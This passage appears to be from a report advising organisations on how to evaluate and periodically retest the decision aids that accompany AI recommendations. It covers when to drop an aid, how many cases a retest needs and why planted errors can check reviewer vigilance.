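An organisation should remove an aid if people using it override fewer of the AI's errors and don't follow enough additional good advice to make up for the harm. It should also remove an aid that slows people down without improving their decisions, provided the exercise was large enough to detect a worthwhile improvement. If a small exercise gives no clear result, it is reasonable to decide by how much time the aid takes. The organisation can keep a one-line provenance note, but should keep a two-page rationale only if there is evidence that it improves decisions. If staff find that an aid's content is often wrong, as with MIT Solve's failure reasons, it shouldn't appear beside a recommendation until someone has fixed it, even if readers like it.

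If reviewers do worse than the AI alone whichever aid they use, the problem may be the reviewers, and changing the display again probably won't help much. The organisation may need reviewers who know more, or it may do better to have the current ones check only two or three facts.

Any of these results may no longer hold once the model changes. In the Air Force experiment with the eight-second plans, one change to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. The newer models' results on Back Bay Battery suggest that an update can also make performance worse.

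The AI-alone test takes little enough effort to repeat whenever the model, its instructions or its data sources change. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% takes about 290 cases per version, or fewer if both versions answer the same cases. Staff should keep the cases private to keep them out of a later model's training data, and should read the new errors as well as count them. A model that used to miss old dates may now miss copied sources, and a display designed for the first kind of error won't help reviewers catch the second.

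Tests with people cost more, so they can wait until the AI's error rate or the kind of error it makes has clearly changed, but they should run at least once a year. The yearly test is worth running even if the model stays the same, because people change as they get used to a tool, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time. The test matters more as the AI improves, because an officer who hasn't seen a wrong recommendation for six months may have stopped looking for one. Planting an error is a safe way to find out whether that has happened.
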